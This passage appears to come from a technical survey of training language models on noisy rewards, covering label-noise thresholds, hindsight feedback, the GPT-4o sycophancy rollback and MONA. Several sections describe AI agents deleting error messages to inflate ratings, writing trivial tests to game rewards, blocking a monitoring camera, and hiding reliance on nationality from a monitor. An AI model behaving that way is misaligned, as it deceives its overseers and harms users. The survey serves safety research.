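Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens without any correction. Let w be the chance that the model answers a given question wrongly, and let D be the standard deviation of its rewards on that question. After standardisation, right answers score higher than wrong ones by an average of (TPR − FPR)/D. Each update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this gap times w(1 − w), because the model learns from the contrast only if it produces both kinds of answer. Converting log-odds back to a probability brings in another factor of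 w(1 − w). The result is

dw/dt = −η × (TPR − FPR)/D × [w(1 − w)]²

where η sets the size of the updates and t counts them. Everything on the right apart from TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference decides the outcome. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the model drifts without learning. Below zero, wrong answers take over. The equation also shows that a model can't learn from a question it always gets wrong, since w(1 − w) is then zero.

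Above the threshold, noise slows learning. With TPR − FPR = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards, and the delay grows towards the end. If the checker never rejects a right answer, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². Otherwise it falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting a small w to a hundredth of its value takes 100 times as many steps, compared with ten times as many at the faster rate.

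To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the true rewards at rates they chose and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
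| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction changes at zero, and a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss eliminated almost all of the model's ability.

In the two rows with a difference of 0.3, wrong approvals did more harm than wrong rejections. The main equation can explain this result, although the late-stage formulas suggest the reverse. At the starting accuracy, D is about 0.19 for the checker that never approves a wrong answer and 0.44 for the one that never rejects a right one, so the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker. When right answers are rare, that checker's approvals are rare too, and standardisation gives each one a large weight.

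The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning has less support than the claim about the threshold. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still far apart, so their convergence to the same endpoint is a prediction. That prediction also depends on leaving out the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the equation has a balance point at which some wrong answers remain. More of them remain when TPR − FPR is smaller, so noise also lowers the final accuracy.

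The threshold doesn't hold for every model and judge. In Gupta and Joshi's review, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although TPR − FPR was still 0.4. In another study, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model performing worse than before. If a judge errs at the same rate on correct and incorrect answers, 81% accuracy gives a TPR − FPR of 0.62, well within the range where the threshold predicts learning. Unlike random flips, the AI judges' mistakes presumably had some pattern that the model could pick up.

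By contrast, when rewards were flipped in the same way on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. By the equation alone, the model should have got worse at the flipped questions. Evidently, what it learned from the other 60% carried over to them. The flipped questions had nothing in common, so there was no false rule to learn from them, as there would be if the errors came from a misconception.

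### Replacing suspect answer keys

In mathematics, the error is often in the answer key. A right answer then never matches the key, so TPR is zero for that question. If the model never gives the key's wrong answer, FPR is also zero, every attempt earns the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes gives that answer, FPR is above zero and TPR − FPR is negative, so the model learns to repeat the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction without using the two rates, calling the first kind of wrong label inactive and the second active.

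They found that early in training a model improves at about the same pace on questions with right and wrong keys. Their explanation is a tug-of-war. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, G and G′ the average strength of the push from right and wrong keys, and γ the degree to which progress on one question helps with another. Right answers gain ground if γ(1 − ρ)G > ρG′, or

ρ < γG / (γG + G′)

If both pushes are equally strong and half the progress carries over, the model can tolerate an answer key that is wrong on up to a third of the questions. This assumes the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key.

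With half the keys wrong, the model's most common answer soon became right on more than 60% of the questions. At that point the model was a better guide than its labels, and Yang and colleagues built a method on this, online label refinement. In each pass through the data, the model answers every question several times, and the method records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After an initial period, it replaces the key with the current majority answer if two conditions hold:

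- a straight line fitted to the majority's share over all passes so far rises by more than a set amount per pass (0.05 generally worked best);
- the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been in the majority.

Otherwise, the original key stays. Suppose the key is 15, but the model's most common answer in six successive passes is 12, which it gives in 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of its eight attempts. A line fitted to these shares rises by 0.075 per pass, so 12 becomes the key.

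They tried this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8% before training.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive: original → refined | Active: original → refined |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% → 44.9% | 38.2% → 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% → 44.4% | 37.0% → 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% → 44.9% | 35.5% → 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% → 38.9% | 35.0% → 37.2% |
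| 90% | 36.2% → 37.4% | 21.7% → 25.1% |

The gains average 3.6 points for inactive errors and 3.9 for active ones. With 90% active errors, ordinary training made the model worse than it was before training, and refinement only restored it to that starting level. When half the keys were wrong, more than 90% of the replacement keys were right, and dropping either condition lowered that figure by about 20 points.

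Refinement revises a judgment without new outside evidence, so the model can correct an overseer's mistakes only where it doesn't share them. If it has learned the same misconception from the same books, it will grow more confident in a majority answer that matches the faulty answer key, and both conditions will be met.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses both another language model and the reward model itself to correct the labels for training a reward model that judges single steps in a solution. The usual automatic label counts a step as right if a model that continues from it can reach the correct final answer. This can mislabel a wrong step that the model later repairs, or a right step that it follows with a mistake. Xie and colleagues first had another language model discard successes that depended on such a repair.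 They then trained the reward model several times, each time replacing a label with the reward model's own score if the two were far apart. On a 100-point measure that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions, the reward model scored 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. The order matters because a reward model's disagreement with a label is good evidence against the label only once most labels are right.

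### The same questions with corrected labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong training labels in an earlier study were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. The earlier study was one of several suggesting that correcting for label errors was unnecessary. It had reported that a model trained on labels that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the accuracy of the same model trained on clean labels.

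Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem. They compared the "wrong" labels with those lists, first with a program and then with GPT-5 as a judge. They removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100.

Trained on truly wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than when trained on clean ones, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy to reproduce, and its rewards were on average 149% higher than with clean labels. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. Smaller shares of wrong labels reduced accuracy less, by about 1.5 points at 10%, but Zhu and Kang found no share that was harmless.

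Zhu and Kang then tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. One was a correction for noisy rewards, related to the unbiased formula, and they gave it the true noise rate. None reliably beat ordinary GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with clean labels. The earlier argument about misconceptions explains why knowing the rate didn't help. The correction treats every question as equally likely to have a wrong label, so it can't identify which rewards are wrong.

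Zhu and Kang's last experiment is the closest thing in this literature to a direct comparison of provisional and revised judgments. It uses BIRD, a popular collection of questions about databases, each labeled with a query that a person wrote in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. Zhu and Kang drew 600 questions at random from BIRD's training set. Where a query was wrong, one researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it independently, and they repeated this until the correction passed. A third person helped with the two cases where they could not agree. They corrected 372 of the 600 labels, or 62%.

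Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones. A model could run its query, look at the result and try again. It earned a reward of 1 if its final query returned the same data as the human-written query. Training went through the questions ten times with 16 attempts each, so a faulty label could cause 160 wrong rewards on the same question. For the final test, they used 498 other BIRD questions. The company Arcwise had already corrected 161 of these, and the researchers checked its corrections.

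Every model did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse with the original labels. The noise correction, with its rate set to 62%, left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and one model did significantly worse with it than with no correction.

In the notation used so far, the original query is p and the corrected one is y. The researchers who corrected the queries had the same questions and databases as the first annotators, so the revisions didn't reflect new information. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and easily missed details of the data, so they were tied to particular questions rather than being random flips.

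The models could learn even though most labels were wrong, perhaps because the reward compares the data a query returns, and a flawed query can return the right data. Many faulty labels also probably had no effect on training, since a model may never reproduce a peculiar human mistake. If so, much of the damage came from wasted questions. Training on only the 228 questions whose labels needed no correction would have shown how much of the damage this explains, but Zhu and Kang don't report such a test. The result would matter to developers because deleting doubtful labels takes far less work than correcting them.

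### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the conflicts disappear once researchers separate random flips from labels that follow the model's own mistakes. The success of corrections based on error rates also depends on the kind of error. In the studies they review, sending about a tenth of a checker's rejections to a small second model was enough to estimate how often the checker rejected right answers. Using that estimate to correct training raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the errors depended only on an answer's format. The same approach gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers and failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels.

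But the kind of error can't be the whole explanation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also used the model's own mistakes, replacing correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels replaced, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even with 70% replaced. Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced, and so did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training data.

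Rahman and colleagues attribute this to what a model knows beforehand. They gave a small Llama model extra training on mathematical text and then on worked solutions, after which it could learn even with 70% of the labels wrong. When a model already knows the subject, the reward mostly brings out existing ability, and a minority of right labels may be enough. This helps little if an overseer wants to teach a model something new. The contamination that Zhu and Kang discovered is also a risk. A right answer that the checking program doesn't recognise is quite likely to be the model's most common "wrong" answer.

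The choice of test can also obscure how much label errors matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest word for word in more than half of cases, compared with about 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. When almost any reward raises the score, a small difference in results between good and bad labels is weak evidence of how much the labels matter. The database experiment is more informative because it used five models from different developers and a different kind of task.

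Zhu and Kang's negative results are compatible with the gains from online label refinement, because the methods they tested change how the model learns from a label, while refinement changes the label itself. But Yang and colleagues created their active errors during training, using wrong answers that the model had just written. A different mistake could therefore serve as the label in each pass, which is probably easier to outvote than a human error that stays the same. The 600 database questions, with both sets of labels, would make a harder test, because researchers could count how many of the 372 faulty labels the method repaired and how many of the 228 sound ones it made wrong.

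## When the model can influence the judgment

So far the model has had no influence on how well the overseer judges its work. In the worked example about program quality, the overseer's impression of security was s = b + n, and raw impressions made good labels because the model had no control over n. A model that learns to write reassuring comments in its code can raise n without improving b. The reward then goes up even though the program is no more secure.

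### The limits of misleading a rational overseer

Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The overseer sees only the log and scores each installation by the probability that it worked. When an installation fails, the agent deletes the error message with probability h.

An overseer who knows h can allow for it. Clean logs come from the half of installations that worked and from a further h/2 that failed silently, so a clean log means success with probability 1/(1 + h). A log with an error message scores 0. The average score is

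(1 + h)/2 × 1/(1 + h) + (1 − h)/2 × 0 = 1/2

for every value of h. Deleting more messages makes clean logs more common but lowers the score of each one, and the two effects cancel exactly. An overseer who wrongly believes that h = 0 gives every clean log a 1. An agent that deletes every message then gets a perfect average, although half its installations fail.

Lang, Foote and colleagues prove the general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their overseer knows the model's policy (how likely it is to take each action in each situation) and how the environment responds, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The average score then equals the policy's true average value, even if the overseer sees none of the work, because E[y | what the overseer sees], averaged over everything the overseer might see, is E[y].

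Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Keeping up with the policy is especially hard for raters, because every training update changes it. A rater is using the wrong h if their expectations come from last month's model, or from human colleagues who don't delete error messages.

The guarantee also covers only the average score, while reinforcement learning compares individual outputs. With h = 0.5, the informed overseer gives a clean log 2/3. A failed installation therefore scores 2/3 if the agent deletes the message and 0 if it doesn't, so training makes deletion more common. The overseer responds by lowering the score for clean logs, but deleting the message still scores higher than leaving it. Once h reaches 1, every log is clean and scores 0.5. The average score has been correct throughout, but the scores no longer distinguish working installations from broken ones.

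This overseer would also pass the economists' tests of efficiency, since every score was the best forecast possible from the log. The variance of the scores would give a better warning, because it falls from 0.25 when h = 0 to zero when h = 1. But it also falls when all the work becomes good, so a developer would have to audit some installations to find out why the variance had fallen.

### Raters who see only part of the work

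Lang and colleagues' main results concern raters who don't know the policy. These raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and score the work by its expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, ordinary training on human feedback finds the policy whose work looks best to them.

The analysis separates two kinds of error. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the work, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average amount by which they underestimate it, counting overestimates as zero. Then

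average p − average y = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose no policy has both the highest average p and the highest average y. The policy with the highest p then has a lower y than the policy with the highest y, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as increasing overestimation while getting a better score, and overjustification as reducing underestimation at the expense of the work's real value. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but allows any rule for forming beliefs. It makes no assumption about intent, so a model can inflate its results without planning to deceive.

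Overjustification is the less familiar problem. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers because no time is left to discuss what to do next.

Both problems appear in their examples of an agent that installs software while a human reads the log. In one, the agent can switch off error messages before trying to install a package. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the human assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to no attempt. With invented values of −1 for a visible failure, −3 for a hidden one and 0 for no attempt, a log without the package gets an expected score of −3q. When q is below one-third, that is higher than the score for a visible failure, so the human will reward the agent for hiding the error.

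In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to print a long log that the human would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 4, a success with a long log 3 and no attempt 0, and failures are rare. If the human believes silence means success with probability q, silence scores 4q. When q is below three-quarters, the human is too sceptical and scores the long log higher. When q is above three-quarters, silence scores higher, but skipping the installation also produces silence and never risks an error message, so the agent learns to skip it. The quiet, honest installation is never the agent's best choice, whatever q is. Making raters suspicious enough to stop the agent skipping installations would therefore lead it to print long logs instead.

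Lang and colleagues simulated both examples over a range of beliefs and penalties. In the concealment example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the other, it did so in all but four cases. These environments are tiny and artificial, but Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models similarly misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and programs properly.

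### Reconstructing what the rater believed

A developer who knew what a rater believed could still learn from a mistaken rating. If the evaluator thought the robot hand had grasped the ball, the praise is good evidence that people value grasping. Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred, rather than to what the robot did.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, two actions are equally common and worth −1 and 2, and the rater sees a signal that identifies the action correctly two-thirds of the time. After a signal for the worse action, the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. After a signal for the better one, it is 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1. The ratings differ by 1, although the actions' true values differ by 3. A developer who knows how reliable the signal is can recover the true difference by dividing by 2/3 − 1/3, just as dividing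 by TPR − FPR corrects yes-or-no labels.

The method fails when different events always look the same to the human. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The ratings therefore depend only on an average of the two cases, and we can't learn from them how much the human minds the agent switching off messages to hide possible errors. A reward model could fit every rating perfectly and still assign a high value to switching the messages off.

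Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of the installation examples in which ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. The correction found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the ratings were ambiguous, and the researchers attribute one of the successes to luck because the ratings were ambiguous there too. They also construct a case in which a reward function that fits all the ratings leads to worse behaviour than no correction. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

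In these tests the developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Real people don't hold beliefs about every detail of what a computer did, so Lang and Forré describe their beliefs by features, such as whether a program works. Each rating p is then the sum of the rater's beliefs ε about the features, multiplied by the unknown weights R the rater puts on them, which gives one linear equation, p = Σ εR. If a rater assumes that any program that passes its tests also works, the developer can learn only the sum of the weights on "passes its tests" and "works", and so can't tell what the rater would think of a program that passes but doesn't work. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs are varied enough that every possible combination of features can be written as a weighted sum of those beliefs.

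Nobody has a list of the features people use, either. Lang and Forré show that a developer can use a substitute model of the rater's beliefs if it can represent any values and ratings that the true model could produce. A substitute meets this condition if a linear formula can translate its features into the rater's in a way that matches what the rater believes. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic the rater's beliefs. If this worked, a developer could estimate the revision r without waiting for anyone to revise the judgment. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and it requires an AI model that represents a person's mistakes as well as the facts.

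### Showing the rater what happened

Liang and colleagues instead change what the rater knows. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The rating then reflects that outcome (the conversation's hindsight value) rather than the outcome the user expects (its foresight value). A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way, because the simulator predicts how good a product is without reading the conversation. The chatbot can affect the hindsight value only by influencing what the user decides to do.

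For the training data, Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. Each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The customer visited two stores, decided what to buy and said which store had given better service. For hindsight feedback, the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before comparing the stores. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller chatbots for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

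They measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

When the small model Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback in the simulated shop, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. In both cases, the model wrote new responses throughout training. When it learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback did less harm, with a utility of −0.51, perhaps because a model that keeps trying new responses finds more ways to please the rater.

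Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The study counted a return as regret.

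| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The average revision was −1.09 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and +0.02 for the one trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the second chatbot but not significantly for the first, so training on those ratings had made them nearly useless for judging whether the chatbot was helping.

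The benefit extended beyond shopping. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests was 0.44 before this training, 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training without it. The simulated customers also seem to have been realistic. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time.

Shopping for a television with one requirement is an easy case for hindsight, however, because a single fact settles whether the purchase was a mistake. Most advice has consequences that take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the measured difference between two policies is wrong by at most

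γ^(N+1) × (range of possible benefit per step) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ = 0.9 and the benefit per step ranges from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation would have to stay accurate over those 50 steps for this to help.

Users also see only the outcome of the choice they made. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. True utility was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with what they call oracle hindsight, which reveals all the outcome information, but real customers rarely learn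 about the products they didn't buy.

Errors in the simulation also matter. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors give the chatbot no reason to lie, because the conversation can't affect them. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator instead of a large one. But the chatbot does influence which product the customer buys. If the simulator overrates one brand, the optimizer's curse applies again, because the chatbot can get more reward by recommending that brand often, even if everything it says is true.

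### The sycophancy rollback

A company that compared the two shopping chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2025, when it tested the GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw on a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the product. The training reward had also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test relied partly on the same kind of provisional judgment that OpenAI had just trained the model to score well on.

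The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it saw a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

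This case is weaker evidence about what causes sycophancy than the shopping experiment is. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a weakened main reward signal, but it called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It also said that memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user ratings are good.

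OpenAI has promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight. This adds some hindsight, since a user who followed bad advice may have realized it was bad by the time of the later rating. But a model rewarded for satisfaction over many conversations can also gain by changing what the user wants or making the user dependent on it. Delaying the judgment makes it harder to distort with a single flattering reply, but also gives the model more time to influence it.

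### Rewarding only plans the overseer understands

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed a training method to address this danger. In *MONA*, they call the method myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval. The model does a task in steps, and its reward for each step includes the overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be but does not depend on anything that happens later.

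Let uᵢ be the immediate reward at step i, and let pᵢ be the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The two methods choose actions to maximise different totals:

ordinary reinforcement learning: uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + γ²uᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: uᵢ + pᵢ

With ordinary training, a model can discover a plan that nobody understands, because later rewards reinforce the steps that led to them. With MONA, an early step earns more reward only if the overseer can see its value. The model can still act on long-term plans, but only those that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but not later ones.

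They tested this on programming problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Gemini first wrote ten tests from a problem description, and another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Gemini then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the fraction of tests the program passes is added to the reward. If the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. With MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 in both cases, because success at the next step doesn't count.

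The results followed this pattern in ten training runs with each method. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set with the same answer to every question. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower rewards but better programs. Both methods used the same scores, so the improvement didn't come from extra supervision.

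MONA removed the model's incentive to write trivial tests but added none to write thorough ones, so the outcome depended on the tests the model already tended to write. Farquhar and colleagues had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

The overseer's forecasts in the programming experiment were incomplete because they ignored coverage. To vary the forecasts' quality more precisely, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple simulated board called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can then push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

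In the experiment, the approval came from the values of a policy that behaves as intended, with increasing amounts of noise added. The planning horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent maximises its reward, also varied. MONA has a horizon of one step.

With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one did the task properly, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons failed to complete the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon made up for the noise, and even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

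Farquhar and colleagues could find that horizon because they could see the whole board. A developer who relied on the camera would see the measured reward rise with the horizon and have no obvious sign of the point where the agent started to cheat.

### When approval depends on outcomes

One way to improve a forecast is to check what happens next, which Farquhar and colleagues tried in an experiment with loan applications. A model summarised each application and then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer in the artificial data, but the model was supposed to ignore it, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. The decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training, which the monitor didn't detect, but not after training with MONA.

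They then based each summary's approval on an outcome instead of the overseer's forecast. A frozen model, which training could not change, read the summary and made a decision, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The training was still short-sighted, but the dependence on nationality returned. The model being trained no longer had to rely on its later self, because it could influence the frozen model in the same way.

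Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The table lists the safest first.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The model can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be | The model can mislead the overseer about the current step |
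| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The model can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The model finishes the task in a simulator | The model can learn any exploit that works in the simulator |
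| The model finishes the task in the real world | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that asking the overseer to predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they did so in their main experiments. If the stronger predictor is an AI model, it may also gain by steering decisions towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Hudson proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that competition between two or more predictors can remove this incentive if one predictor's gain is always another's loss.

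Researchers don't yet know how much outcome information approval can contain before the protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the board experiment and studies learned approval, warns that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until MONA is no different from ordinary reinforcement learning. The question is more pressing when approval is learned, because a reward model fitted to past results contains outcome information even if it doesn't receive the result of the current action.

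### Foresight or hindsight

Liang and colleagues want to keep the rater's forecast out of the reward, while Farquhar and colleagues want to keep the outcome out. They disagree less than they seem to, because they are concerned with different mistakes. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot misled the customer with a single false statement, and the purchase then revealed the truth. Farquhar and colleagues' programming model wrote tests at one step that corrupted the measure of its success at the next.

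Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which can occur within a single step, and cite the loan experiment as an example of what can go wrong when approval depends on outcomes. RLHS is closest to the case in their ranking where someone finishes the task in a simulator, since a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice. For future models with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to reward forecasts and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to address errors within a step.

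Liang and colleagues don't discuss MONA, but their shopping results point to one of its limits. If a customer's approval is the reward for a reply, MONA will reward a convincing false promise just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent sycophancy. The programming task had a similar weakness, because the model could read the tests and write a program that just printed the expected answers.

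| | The model can't tamper with the outcome | The model can tamper with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It misleads the overseer within one step | Hindsight helps, MONA does not | Neither is enough |
| It needs several steps to gain an unfair reward | Either can help | MONA helps, hindsight can reward the tampering |

The boundary between the rows depends partly on what the developer counts as a step. If a step is a whole day's work, almost any exploit fits inside it, so MONA offers little protection. If each step is a single command, the overseer can judge it more reliably but has to make far more judgments. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

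MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that leading players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked sensible would have discouraged it. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and the program can't tamper with the result. The loss is easier to justify when the measure of success is unreliable. A model trained with MONA may still surpass its overseer, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised.

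Farquhar and colleagues thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits for the systems of 2025, and recommended better monitoring instead, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. Training a model against an imperfect monitor can teach it to avoid detection, because the training penalizes only the misbehavior the monitor catches.

A developer could also use outcomes to teach raters instead of using them as rewards. Raters would study how earlier installations, purchases or programs turned out, then score new work before its outcome was known. An action's outcome would never affect its own reward, but the raters would know better how often a clean log hides a failure. Neither group tested this arrangement. It would work only while the earlier cases resembled the current ones, and a rater who had learned h from last month's model would again be out of date once training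 changed h.

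## Keeping every version of a judgment

Many databases overwrite a rating when someone changes it. This makes it impossible to measure the revision, r = y − p, which requires both the old and new values. Economists avoid this by keeping every vintage of their data.

### A triangle of figures

Every number in a real-time dataset has a period it describes and a publication date. If periods are rows and publication dates are columns, the numbers form a triangle, because a period normally has no figure until it is over. The triangle below shows US real GDP in billions of dollars and is a smaller version of one in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019).

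| Quarter described | Published 2013 Q1 | 2013 Q2 | 2013 Q3 | 2013 Q4 | 2014 Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 Q4 | 13,647.6 | 13,665.4 | 15,539.6 | 15,539.6 | 15,539.6 |
| 2013 Q1 | | 13,750.1 | 15,583.9 | 15,583.9 | 15,583.9 |
| 2013 Q2 | | | 15,648.7 | 15,679.7 | 15,679.7 |
| 2013 Q3 | | | | 15,790.1 | 15,839.3 |
| 2013 Q4 | | | | | 15,965.6 |

Each column is one vintage. Each row shows how statisticians revised the figure for a single quarter, and the diagonal holds the first figure for every quarter. Figures in the same column differ in age. In the last column, the top figure was appearing for the fifth time and the bottom figure for the first.

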